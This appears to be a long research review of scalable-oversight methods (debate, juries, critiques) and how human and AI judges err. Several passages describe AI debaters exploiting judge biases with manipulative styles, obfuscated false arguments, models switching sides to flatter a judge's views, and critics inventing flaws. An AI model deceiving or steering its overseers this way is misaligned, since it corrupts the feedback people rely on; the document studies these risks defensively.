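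Seven of the 11 reversals came from one of the three groups of participants. Without that group, the correction rate for judges with the mistaken belief was 34% and the reversal rate 17%, which looks more like a real response to the arguments. The numbers are too small to show which of these readings is right. Neither experiment had a control group that answered the same question twice without reading anything in between, which would have shown how often people change a weakly held answer anyway.

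These judges also remained wrong more often than right. A preference model trained only on their verdicts from before the debate, 103 wrong and 40 right, would score the wrong answer higher by ln(103/40), or 0.95. If it were trained on their verdicts from after the debate, 80 wrong and 63 right, the gap would shrink to 0.24. In the idealised training case described earlier, a model that started out giving each answer half the time would then still give the wrong one 77% of the time at β = 5. Verdicts from all 324 judges would favour the correct answer, because enough of them held the correct general belief. So debate could help when only some raters share a mistake but still fail when nearly all of them do, unless it corrected considerably more than a third of them.

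The beliefs in this experiment were also weak. Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people would have some opinion but little knowledge. Before the debate, judges in the main condition rated their confidence at 58 out of 100 on average. Across the human experiments, only about two thirds of specific answers matched the person's general belief. Many participants had probably never thought about mirror molecules before they had to choose a statement about them in the survey. For them, the debate supplied missing information, much as it does for a neutral judge.

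The researchers suggest a related reason why debate did not help most of their AI judges. Debate may work best when it supplies facts a judge lacks, and less well when it has to change the judge's existing belief. Their human results can't test this properly, because a person who wrongly thinks supersonic aircraft never existed both lacks a fact and holds a mistaken belief.

### Related questions

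People can learn the right answer to one question without giving up a mistaken belief. To test whether beliefs had changed, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same general topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. This question should be easier for people who now accepted that supersonic aircraft had carried passengers, while merely memorising the ban would help little.

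Judges' accuracy was 50.6% on the questions asked before the debate and 58.4% on the different questions asked afterwards. The paper interprets the second figure, which is close to the 57.6% in the main debate condition, as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. The evidence for this is weak. The final accuracy was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), and the interval for the difference between the two conditions included the possibility that judges were 13 points less accurate on the related question than on the debated one. Some of the apparent gain may also reflect a difference in difficulty between the questions asked before and after the debate.

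Accuracy rose from 31% to 48% among people with the mistaken general belief and fell from 73% to 71% among those with the correct one. The debates may have changed mistaken general beliefs, but the same pattern could also appear if the second set of questions left more people guessing.

### Confidence before and after

Carro and colleagues divided judges in several ways into groups that were more and less confident at the start. The less confident group always gained more from debate, by about 4 to 5 points, though none of these differences was statistically significant. A large difference would have been worrying, because correction most needs to reach people with firm beliefs. But few of these judges were firm believers, so we can't infer from the small differences how such people would react.

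Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68 and also improved accuracy. As in the COVID-19 experiment, people who heard from only one adviser ended up overconfident.

After a debate, judges' confidence helped identify the better verdicts. Keeping only verdicts with a reported confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded nearly three quarters of them. A developer could use such a filter to get cleaner training data. With unwelcome answers, the filter might backfire, because people who reluctantly accept bad news may report low confidence, while those who reject it may sound certain. The filter would then remove correct verdicts and keep wrong ones. The experiment gives no direct evidence of this, but its judges had no reason to find the correct answers unwelcome.

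### Seeing both sides without a debate

Debate always presents the case for each answer, so some of its benefit may come just from seeing both sides. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on controversial issues by comparing arguments among several AI-generated characters with different viewpoints to a search system that presented material for two opposing positions.

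According to the summary by Carro and colleagues, the debate changed people's beliefs no more than the search results did, but it reduced the influence of bias among people who were strongly prone to bias in general. The reduction fits the idea that debate protects people's judgment more than it changes their minds, although it concerns a different outcome. Belief change does not measure accuracy, and a reasonable person may read both sides of a controversial issue and keep the same opinion.

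Neither of the two experiments with answer keys included a condition in which judges read a page of the best evidence for each answer, without rebuttals. If such a page worked as well as a debate, developers could use it instead, which would cost less and give a skilled debater less opportunity to mislead judges.

### Judges who want the answer to be false

Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues measured what their judges hoped was true. For most of the science questions, judges had little apparent reason to care which answer was true. For example, a person who believes that nobody has photographed a black hole loses nothing by learning otherwise.

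The COVID-19 sceptics may have had more at stake. Someone who refused a vaccine, or urged relatives to refuse it, could find it painful to learn that the vaccine worked. But another sceptic might be relieved to learn that a vaccine they had been required to take was safe. Both would count as sceptics in the experiment and might give the same answers. Asking sceptics which answer they would prefer, as well as which they thought was correct, would have distinguished them.

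The confidence ratings can't fill this gap, because judges in both experiments rated only how sure they were of the answer they chose and did not separately estimate how likely the other answer was to be correct. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether a judge found the evidence for the other answer weak, or found it strong but still would not accept that answer.

These experiments leave out three common kinds of unwelcome answer: criticism of the judge, such as a debate about whether the judge's own essay was badly argued; bad news about the judge's own prospects, which the café rater receives; and a conclusion that the judge treated someone unfairly, which would mean feeling guilty or owing an apology. In each case, the judge is also the subject of the debate. They may know relevant facts that the debaters do not, and they may have to act on the verdict. Experiments about exoplanets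 or face masks can't show how people handle either complication.

Several of the studies described earlier have some of the features needed to test debate before biased judges, but not all of them. In the experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people had a personal stake in the live conversations, but there was no opposing adviser and no known right answer. Eil and Rao gave people feedback that had a known correct response, but no arguments. The AI in the conspiracy experiments had no opponent. An experiment that combined these features would have two debaters argue over a verifiable fact about the judge, and hold the same debate before someone with no reason to prefer either answer.

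## Judge errors that debaters can exploit, and whether panels correct them

In the experiments on COVID-19 and unfamiliar science, the debaters did not initially know what the judge believed. Training a system on judges' verdicts would reward it for learning what judges believe and for steering debates towards whatever they predictably get wrong. The damage this "judge hacking" can do depends on the kind of mistakes judges make.

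### Random and systematic errors

Misreading a figure because the phone rang is a random error. If a judge makes such errors on one question in ten and answers every question on three separate occasions, the majority of the three answers will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repetition doesn't correct a systematic error, because the judge makes the same error each time. The café rater who wants the $8,000 to include the assistant's wages will think it does on Monday and again on Thursday.

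Debaters can also exploit systematic errors more easily than random ones. A debater who learns that a certain judge always reads ambiguous costs in the plan's favour can make the debate depend on an ambiguous cost, but no debater can plan around a random distraction such as a ringing phone. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on supervising systems more capable than people, argues that debate is vulnerable for this reason.

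Debate is efficient because it narrows a dispute to one small question, but this also makes the judge's errors easier to exploit. In the prime-number game, the judge settles the dispute by checking one number. If the judge gets 10 small questions in 1,000 wrong, a dispute that ends on a random question will rarely end on one of those. But if a dishonest debater can choose where the dispute ends, a judge who is 99% reliable on ordinary questions could decide many debates wrongly.

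### Tolerating a judge who is sometimes wrong

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a form of debate that stays safe when the judge has such blind spots. Irving assumes that the judge answers at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Irving adds a rule that lets Bob choose a set of up to a share ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes.

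The rule is deliberately hard on Alice, because Bob can correct the judge's mistakes that help her. If she still wins, her case does not depend on any small group of answers, including the wrong ones. Irving concludes that, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement would survive errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

Suppose the café's owner is the judge, and Alice claims that the café will survive its first year. Her case depends on the owner's mistaken answer that the $8,000 covers the wages. Bob marks that question and enters the correct answer, so Alice loses, as she should. Now suppose she correctly claims that the café will run out of money, and her only argument is the missing wages. Bob can mark the same question and enter the wrong answer, and Alice loses again. To win, she needs other arguments for the same conclusion, such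 as the accounts of similar cafés, and more of them than Bob can block within his quota. The rule therefore stops the judge from accepting some false claims, but it also leads the judge to reject true claims that depend on a single point, as bad news often does.

The share ε also depends on which questions are counted. Irving considers the ordinary questions that people face and the questions that trained debaters would put to a judge, and warns that the two sets could be very different. If the judge gets 10 questions in 1,000 wrong, and debaters steer half of their debates to those 10, the judge will be wrong in half of all debates. Irving points out that developers can always observe which questions the debaters ask, but may not know the ordinary mix. However, observing the questions does not tell developers how often the judge answers them correctly.

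Bob's set of marked questions could also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy, one question at a time, whether Bob would replace the answer. Developers could then sample questions to check that Bob keeps to the quota. However, the copy might have to work out a lot of strategy in advance, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid this.

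In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment. For many questions people would want a judge to answer, nobody has an independent source of correct answers to compare with the judge's. Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's rule. The questions relevant to one dispute are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob might replace every relevant answer without exceeding the quota. Dai offered this second point as an analogy from the theory of computation and was unsure how far it applied.

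Irving replied to the first point with two suggestions. Where more time, people and expertise lead to more accurate answers, developers can compare ordinary answers with these careful ones to estimate how often the ordinary ones are wrong. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It bases the tolerance on what still lets the system make progress, and the judge's real error rate may be higher than that.

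The first option works quite well for many unwelcome answers. An accountant with no stake in the café can determine whether the plan includes the wages, so researchers could measure how often owners misjudge their own plans. Dai's objection is harder to answer when the careful team hopes for the same answer as the judge, as it might on a question where almost everyone does.

### Arguments the judge cannot check

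An honest debater can also lose before an unbiased judge. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into pieces so difficult that nobody can find the faulty one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a huge number that is the product of two large primes. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that a factor exists, but finding it would take more computing power than either has. Bob, the honest debater, therefore knows that Alice is wrong but can't say which range contains a factor.

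In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose she has made ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will usually pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she then splits that claim into ten in the same way, his error shrinks to about one point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

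Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can resist a dishonest Alice in this way with computing effort comparable to hers. An honest Alice can also win, provided small changes in the probabilities of her separate claims have only a small effect on her conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, that remains the majority finding even if up to a sixth of all the studies turn out to be seriously flawed. An argument that fails if a single uncertain step is wrong may not meet this condition even if its conclusion is true, much as it may fail under Irving's rule.

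The proof for prover-estimator debate assumes that the human judgment at the end of the debate is correct. The method therefore addresses arguments that the judge cannot check, but not a judge who can check an answer and refuses to accept it. One way to tell these failures apart is to put the same final question to a competent person with no stake in it. That person will also be stuck if the problem is obfuscation, but will probably answer easily if the problem is the judge's bias.

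Bias could also train the estimator to give wrong probabilities. Imagine the café debate comes down to the claim that the $8,000 includes the wages. Bob honestly puts the probability at 10%. Alice says this is too low, and the owner, acting as judge, rules that the wages are included. The protocol treats the ruling as the truth, so it rewards Alice for exposing an error of 90 points. After enough such losses, Bob would learn to answer 90%. His probabilities would then predict owners' rulings well but would be a poor guide to what the plans contain.

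### Styles of argument that sway judges

Judges can also make mistakes when they are trying to be accurate. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective case and decide which of two suspects was guilty. The judges had not read the original story. Both debaters had the same facts and were told not to invent any. In most debates, one side argued in a style aimed at a known bias, using anchoring (the pull of whatever a person hears first), logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or sheer length. The researchers gave this style to the side accusing the real culprit in half of these debates and to the side accusing an innocent suspect in the other half, to separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

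On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half of its debates would win about 59% with such a style. In the simple model of an unwilling judge, this is like adding 1.4-to-1 evidence for that side. The effect is small compared with the 8-to-1 critique of the café plan, but it could decide a close case. Training could also enlarge it. In the idealised case of Shapira and colleagues, a style with this advantage over an otherwise equal argument would grow from half of a model's output to about 85% at β = 5.

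The estimates for the individual styles were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant individually, and they did not differ detectably from one another. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that judges respond to manipulative presentation, but it does not show which kinds influence them.

Liu and colleagues also screened the debates, keeping a manipulated version only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. Without screening, the average effect of such styles may be smaller. But training on verdicts would also select for styles that sway judges, on a much larger scale. In addition, only one side in each debate used a manipulative style. When a single model plays both sides in training, both may pick up the same tricks, and the effects might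 partly cancel out.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so about 60% chose the first speaker in both cases. The manipulated side won 67% of verdicts when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the 22-point gap in accuracy may be due to one pair of stories being easier.

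After the verdict, the judges were asked whether either side had seemed biased. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the other judges. Noticing the manipulation may have helped judges discount it, or judges who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. Either way, only 30% identified the manipulated side, so most judges could not have corrected for the manipulation.

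Among the 242 judges who explained their decisions, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether directing judges' attention to such evidence helps. But the difference might also arise because careful judges are more likely to mention physical evidence, or because some cases had more of it pointing to the culprit.

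The experiment left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's existing beliefs, because the researchers judged it hard to manipulate through the text alone. Participants also had no reason to want either suspect to be guilty, and they earned an extra 50 cents for naming the real culprit, so the 8.6 points were measured in people who wanted to be right. In a debate about the judge's own business, a debater could use the same styles to argue for the conclusion the judge hopes for. We can't tell from the detective cases how large the combined effect would be.

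### Debaters who know what the judge prefers

A debater that knows the judge's views can use them before the argument begins, by choosing which side to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied this with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 145 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They first identified the answer each model gave consistently across rewordings of a question. They then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and asked the model which side it preferred to defend. In one example, the model put duty ahead of retribution, so they described a vindictive judge who leaned towards vigilante justice.

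All four models often gave up their own answer for the one that suited the judge, but they seldom switched when the researchers described no judge. Having an opponent did not reliably discourage switching. The two OpenAI models switched more often before a debate than before a consultancy, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often before a consultancy.

The experiment does not show that switching helps debaters. The verdicts came from another AI model, which was told to be objective and did not play the character in the description. That judge found debaters more persuasive when they defended their original answers. It also favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found with people, so an order effect measured on one kind of judge may not apply to another.

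The original game lets debaters choose their sides freely, which could be a serious weakness where answers are unwelcome. Suppose both debaters know that the judge owns the café and rejects bad news even after hearing good arguments for it. Whoever defends the unwelcome answer will lose, so both debaters do best by calling the plan sound, and neither mentions the missing wages.

Developers could prevent this by assigning one debater to each answer, as most experimenters do. They could also withhold information about the judge, since the four models rarely switched without it. But withholding information would not help much when the judge has asked the question, because a person who asks whether "my café" will survive has already shown the debaters which answer they would like.

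### What a panel can correct

If one judge has blind spots, other judges may have different ones. As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes debate-by-jury, in which several human judges oversee the same debate. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but may amplify an error that jurors share.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the underlying arithmetic in 1785. Suppose three jurors decide independently, each with a probability p of being right. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has the probability

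p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. At p = 0.4, it is about 35%. Larger panels magnify the difference:

| Each juror is right | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 101 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 71% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 29% | 2% |

A panel therefore strengthens whichever tendency its members already have. If most people would reject a correct answer because they dislike it, a larger panel will reject it more reliably.

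Real jurors are rarely independent, even when they vote in secret and never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, shared concepts and even room temperature can push their votes the same way. Jurors who oversee the same debate are also all influenced by that debate, so one misleading argument can deceive all of them. Giving each juror a separate debate on the same question would remove part of this shared influence, but it would require running more debates.

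*SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, uses a standard formula for what correlation does to a panel. Let K be the number of jurors, q the probability that each is wrong, and ρ the average correlation between two jurors' errors. The share of jurors who are wrong then varies from question to question with a variance of

q(1 − q)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Seven jurors cut the variance to a seventh of a single juror's when ρ is zero. When ρ is 0.3, they cut it only as much as 2.5 independent jurors would, and no panel, however large, can cut it more than 3.3 independent jurors would. In the *SLMJury* experiments, the best panel of three models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model.

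Averages can also hide the questions on which a panel does harm. Suppose jurors are right 70% of the time on most questions, but only 30% of the time on the one question in five where the correct answer is unwelcome to most people. Their errors are otherwise independent.

| Questions | One juror | Seven jurors | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome correct answer (one in five) | 30% | 13% | close to 0% |
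| All others | 70% | 87% | close to 100% |
| Overall | 62% | 72% | close to 80% |

Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would adopt the panel, even though it makes verdicts on unwelcome answers less accurate. As the panel grows very large, its overall accuracy approaches a ceiling, which in this example is the share of questions on which a typical juror is more likely to be right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general version of this result and concludes that even huge groups remain fallible.

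The harm would carry over into training. If a preference model learned from single jurors' verdicts on the unwelcome questions, it would score the wrong answer higher than the right one by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If it learned from the majority verdicts of seven-person panels, the gap would be about 1.9. A developer who collects several judgments per question could keep the gap at 0.85 by training on the individual votes instead of the majority's decision, though the model would still favour the wrong answer.

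### Human panels after a debate

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of combining judges in debates on unfamiliar science. For the two voting methods, they grouped the answers of people who had already judged debates individually, and compared each group's vote before and after the debate. In the other two methods, people read a debate, answered, held a discussion and answered again.

| Method | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
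|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | no discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | no discussion |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The voting figures count group decisions, while the discussion figures count individual answers. Both voting methods did significantly better after the debate than before it (p = 0.028 for each, adjusted for multiple tests).

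Weighted voting reached the highest accuracy of any protocol with human judges, but most of its 19-point gain may not come from weighting or voting. The gain was measured by comparing the same groups before and after they read a debate, so it mainly reflects the debate's effect. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups. If there were 72, weighted voting gave the correct answer in two more groups than a plain majority did, both before and after the debate, and the debate produced a net gain of 14 groups under either method.

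Condorcet's jury theorem explains the rest fairly well. The votes apparently came from about 220 people, or three per group. About 47% of individuals were right before the debate and 61% after it, a gain of 14 points. A majority vote among three independent judges with those accuracies would be right 46% of the time before the debate and 66% after it, a gain of 20 points, close to what the voting groups achieved. Voting enlarged the gain because debate moved the average judge's accuracy from just below 50% to well above it.

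Discussion among people did not improve their accuracy. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Of 127 participants, 80 had the right answer before the discussion and 79 afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation is useful mainly when people bring different information and perspectives to it. These participants were not experts and had just read a debate on the topic, so they may have had little left to tell one another.

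In the fourth condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models instructed to argue for opposite statements. The number of people with the right answer rose from 57 to 60 out of 105, a change that chance could easily produce. So further argument after the debate made little difference, whether it came from people or AI.

The voting groups drew on people with correct and with mistaken general beliefs. Panels whose members all shared the mistake would probably have done worse. Using each group's individual accuracy after the debate and assuming independent errors, one can estimate how separate panels would perform:

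| General belief of all jurors | One juror after debate | Three jurors | Seven jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| Mistaken | 44% | 41% | 37% |

Judges with the mistaken belief were still right less than half the time after debate, so taking a majority vote among them would undo part of their improvement. A majority vote can raise accuracy further when debate has persuaded most jurors of the correct answer, but it lowers accuracy when debate has persuaded only a large minority.

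When an answer is unwelcome, weighting jurors by confidence could backfire for the same reason as filtering them by confidence. If two jurors reluctantly accept that the café plan leaves out the wages, with confidence of 40 and 45, a third who reports 90 that the plan is sound outweighs the two combined.

### Choosing jurors for unwelcome answers

Some answers are unwelcome to only one person, such as the café owner, and replacing that person as judge can work better than outvoting them. Suppose the owner would judge the plan correctly 30% of the time and each stranger 65%, with independent errors. A majority vote of three strangers would be correct 72% of the time. With the owner and two strangers, it would be correct 56% of the time, which is worse than one stranger alone.

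Strangers may still want to be kind, though, and may know less about the business. Other answers are unwelcome to almost everyone available to judge them. If the question is whether a town's main employer will close, local people know the company best and have the most to lose if it closes. A panel of outsiders would not share their wish for it to stay open, but would know less about the company.

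Choosing jurors is even harder when a debater looks for weaknesses. In a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues discuss, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that diverse juries may reduce judge hacking, but that a jury must be reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer towards, not only on average. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their own panels this way, because their debaters argued for fixed statements.

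A rough calculation shows how different the two standards are. Suppose each juror has a given blind spot with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of seven jurors share it is 3.3%. But if a debater can search through 50 unrelated blind spots, the chance that a majority shares at least one of them is about 82%. With 15 jurors, it falls to about 19%. Larger panels are therefore a useful defence against weaknesses that few people have, but not against those that most people have, which may well include a liking for good news about one's own plans.

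## Critiques and other simple aids for the rater

A panel needs several judges for every question, and each may have to read a long debate. Developers who collect thousands of ratings need a method that takes less labor. One option is to show a single rater a short critique of the answer before they score it.

### From answer to verdict

In its basic form, critique has three steps:

1. A model answers a question.
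2. Another model, or a copy of the same one, reads the answer and writes down the flaws it finds.
3. The rater reads the answer and the critique and gives a verdict.

Unlike a debater, the critic does not have to defend a rival answer, and the rater can reject both the answer and the critique. A critique of the pleasant café answer, for example, could point out that it leaves out wages.

When a critique is also hard to judge, recursive critique has another model critique it, and so on until the judge can decide. A second critic might object that the plan lists the wages on a separate page, and a third might reply that this page covers only the second year. The judge can then settle the dispute by checking the date on that page.

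Recursion helps only if each level is easier to judge than the one before. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, call this a key assumption and give a case where it fails. Judging a proposal to solve climate change may raise complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change. A judge who could not assess the proposal would be no better able to assess a critique of it.

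### Real flaws and invented ones

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique short summaries of stories and articles. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. People with the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted, and people found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without.

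The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each listed flaw was real. They judged about the same share real with the model's help (71%) as without it (73%). But people with help wrote longer lists, so they also listed more false flaws, about 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2.

Critiques also lowered the average rating of AI-written summaries, from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Without an answer key, nobody could tell how much of this drop was deserved. The model critiqued even perfect summaries, and Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

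Two years later, another OpenAI team tested critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, by reinforcement learning on contractors' ratings of critiques. To obtain code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe them. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

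CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than people did. The team could adjust how many problems CriticGPT raised, but longer critiques listed more invented bugs as well as more real ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between real and invented bugs would produce the best training data, and finding out would have meant collecting a full set of ratings for each setting.

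They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read its critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers rated flawless. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. A contractor might also lower a rating because a false critique sounded convincing. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases but add new ones that are consistent across raters.

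When a critic invents flaws, all of its critiques become weaker evidence. Suppose a critic reports missing wages in 80% of the plans that leave them out and in 10% of the plans that include them. For a rater who cannot check, the report is 8-to-1 evidence that the wages are missing, as strong as the café critique in the simple model of an unwilling judge. If the critic instead reports missing wages in 40% of the plans that include them, the report is only 2-to-1 evidence. A rater who checks the plan does not need to rely on these rates.

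### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each further level of critique is easier to judge. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 for each of five tasks. Some people answered directly. Others read two of these answers, compared them and gave their own. At the next level, people read two such critiques along with the original answers, then gave their own answer.

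Each further level adds more people's work to a verdict, and that alone might raise accuracy. So the team also took majority votes among separate answers, or among separate critiques, using about the same total effort as one critique of critiques. The last column of the table gives the result of the better vote.

| Task | Answer alone | Critique of two answers | Critique of two critiques | Best vote for equal effort |
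|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, and people generally took no longer to decide. Outside mathematics, however, the critique of critiques had almost no advantage over the votes. In the other four tasks it led by at most one question, or 1.6 percentage points. A third level, which the team tried on two tasks, beat the best vote by four points in English and by under three in mathematics. Recursive critique therefore worked about as well as asking several people and counting votes, perhaps slightly better.

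Wen and colleagues then had the same people judge AI models in two tests with harder questions, each using a smaller and a larger model. The models usually did better than the people on these questions. Seeing two AI answers raised people's accuracy by 9 to 33 points. Adding the AI's critiques changed it by −3 to +8 points, and adding critiques of those critiques changed it by −5 to +8. In three of the four cases, people were less accurate with the critiques of critiques than with the critiques alone. The samples are too small to establish a decline, but most of the benefit clearly came from the answers.

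The team also tested AI critics, which mostly gained little from recursion. When both answers were wrong, one small model found the right answer 14% of the time and another 1%, and further levels of recursion did not help. Critics could fail in the same way when the right answer is unwelcome. If a model has learned to please, both of its answers may praise the café plan, and a critic that compares them may never mention the wages. Wen and colleagues do not report how often people recovered from two wrong answers.

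### When a single critique is enough

In the experiments on debate without a hidden text, almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal therefore suggest saving compute by having the judge score each answer after reading just one independent critique. Their critic could agree with the answer as well as attack it, so it didn't have to invent faults in correct answers.

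For the three pairs of models that benefited, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and they rejected correct answers about as often. Developers want this combination from a critique. More computing power alone does not explain the benefit, because on programming problems, a second adviser that independently solved the problem and defended its own solution did not close the gap.

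Debate had helped only when two conditions held: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. It was not enough for the strong model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true of all five pairs. Judges in the two failing pairs often treated the critique as testimony, summarising who had said what without testing any of it. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself:

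| Strong model and judge | Checked, answer only | Checked, answer and critique | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% | yes |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | yes |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% | no |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% | no |

In the failing pairs, the critique seems to have replaced the judge's own checking. Even the successful judges ended up within three points of their critics' accuracy, so checking did not let them improve on the critic overall. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. The two failing pairs also consisted of generally weaker models, which could explain both why the judges didn't check and why they didn't benefit.

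All these judges were AI models working on code and logic puzzles. The condition about the critic might easily hold for a human rater with a café plan, because a competent critic will notice missing wages more reliably than a hopeful owner will. The condition about checking is more doubtful, because owners can check the plan in a minute but may not want to.

### Raters who already trust the AI

People do not always check, even when they have time, money and no stake in the answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) begins by reanalysing an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model might have helped. If so, longer conversations should have produced better answers. But on factual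 questions, conversations that ended in a right answer had fewer human messages on average (4.5) than those that ended in a wrong one (5.6). People did best when they sent no messages.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the chatbot is right on 70% of the rest. Together they get 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82% right, even though the person never catches a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer. As models learn more, people have less knowledge to add. The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern also did not appear on questions about long stories, where prior knowledge would not have helped.

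The strategy fails for the café rater. An owner who wrongly feels sure that the $8,000 includes the wages will overrule a correct chatbot, and one who feels unsure will defer to the chatbot even when it flatters.

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language) that few participants could answer unaided. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, whose initial answers were right for three of the four, so the model alone would have scored 75%. Half of the people first read an argument for each possible answer. People scored 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, the latter significantly worse than the model.

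The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), separates these results by whether the model was right. People who had read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, and they did not do clearly worse when it was right. This analysis was exploratory, and there was no significant overall gain, but it is some evidence that reading an argument for the other side can protect people from an AI's mistakes.

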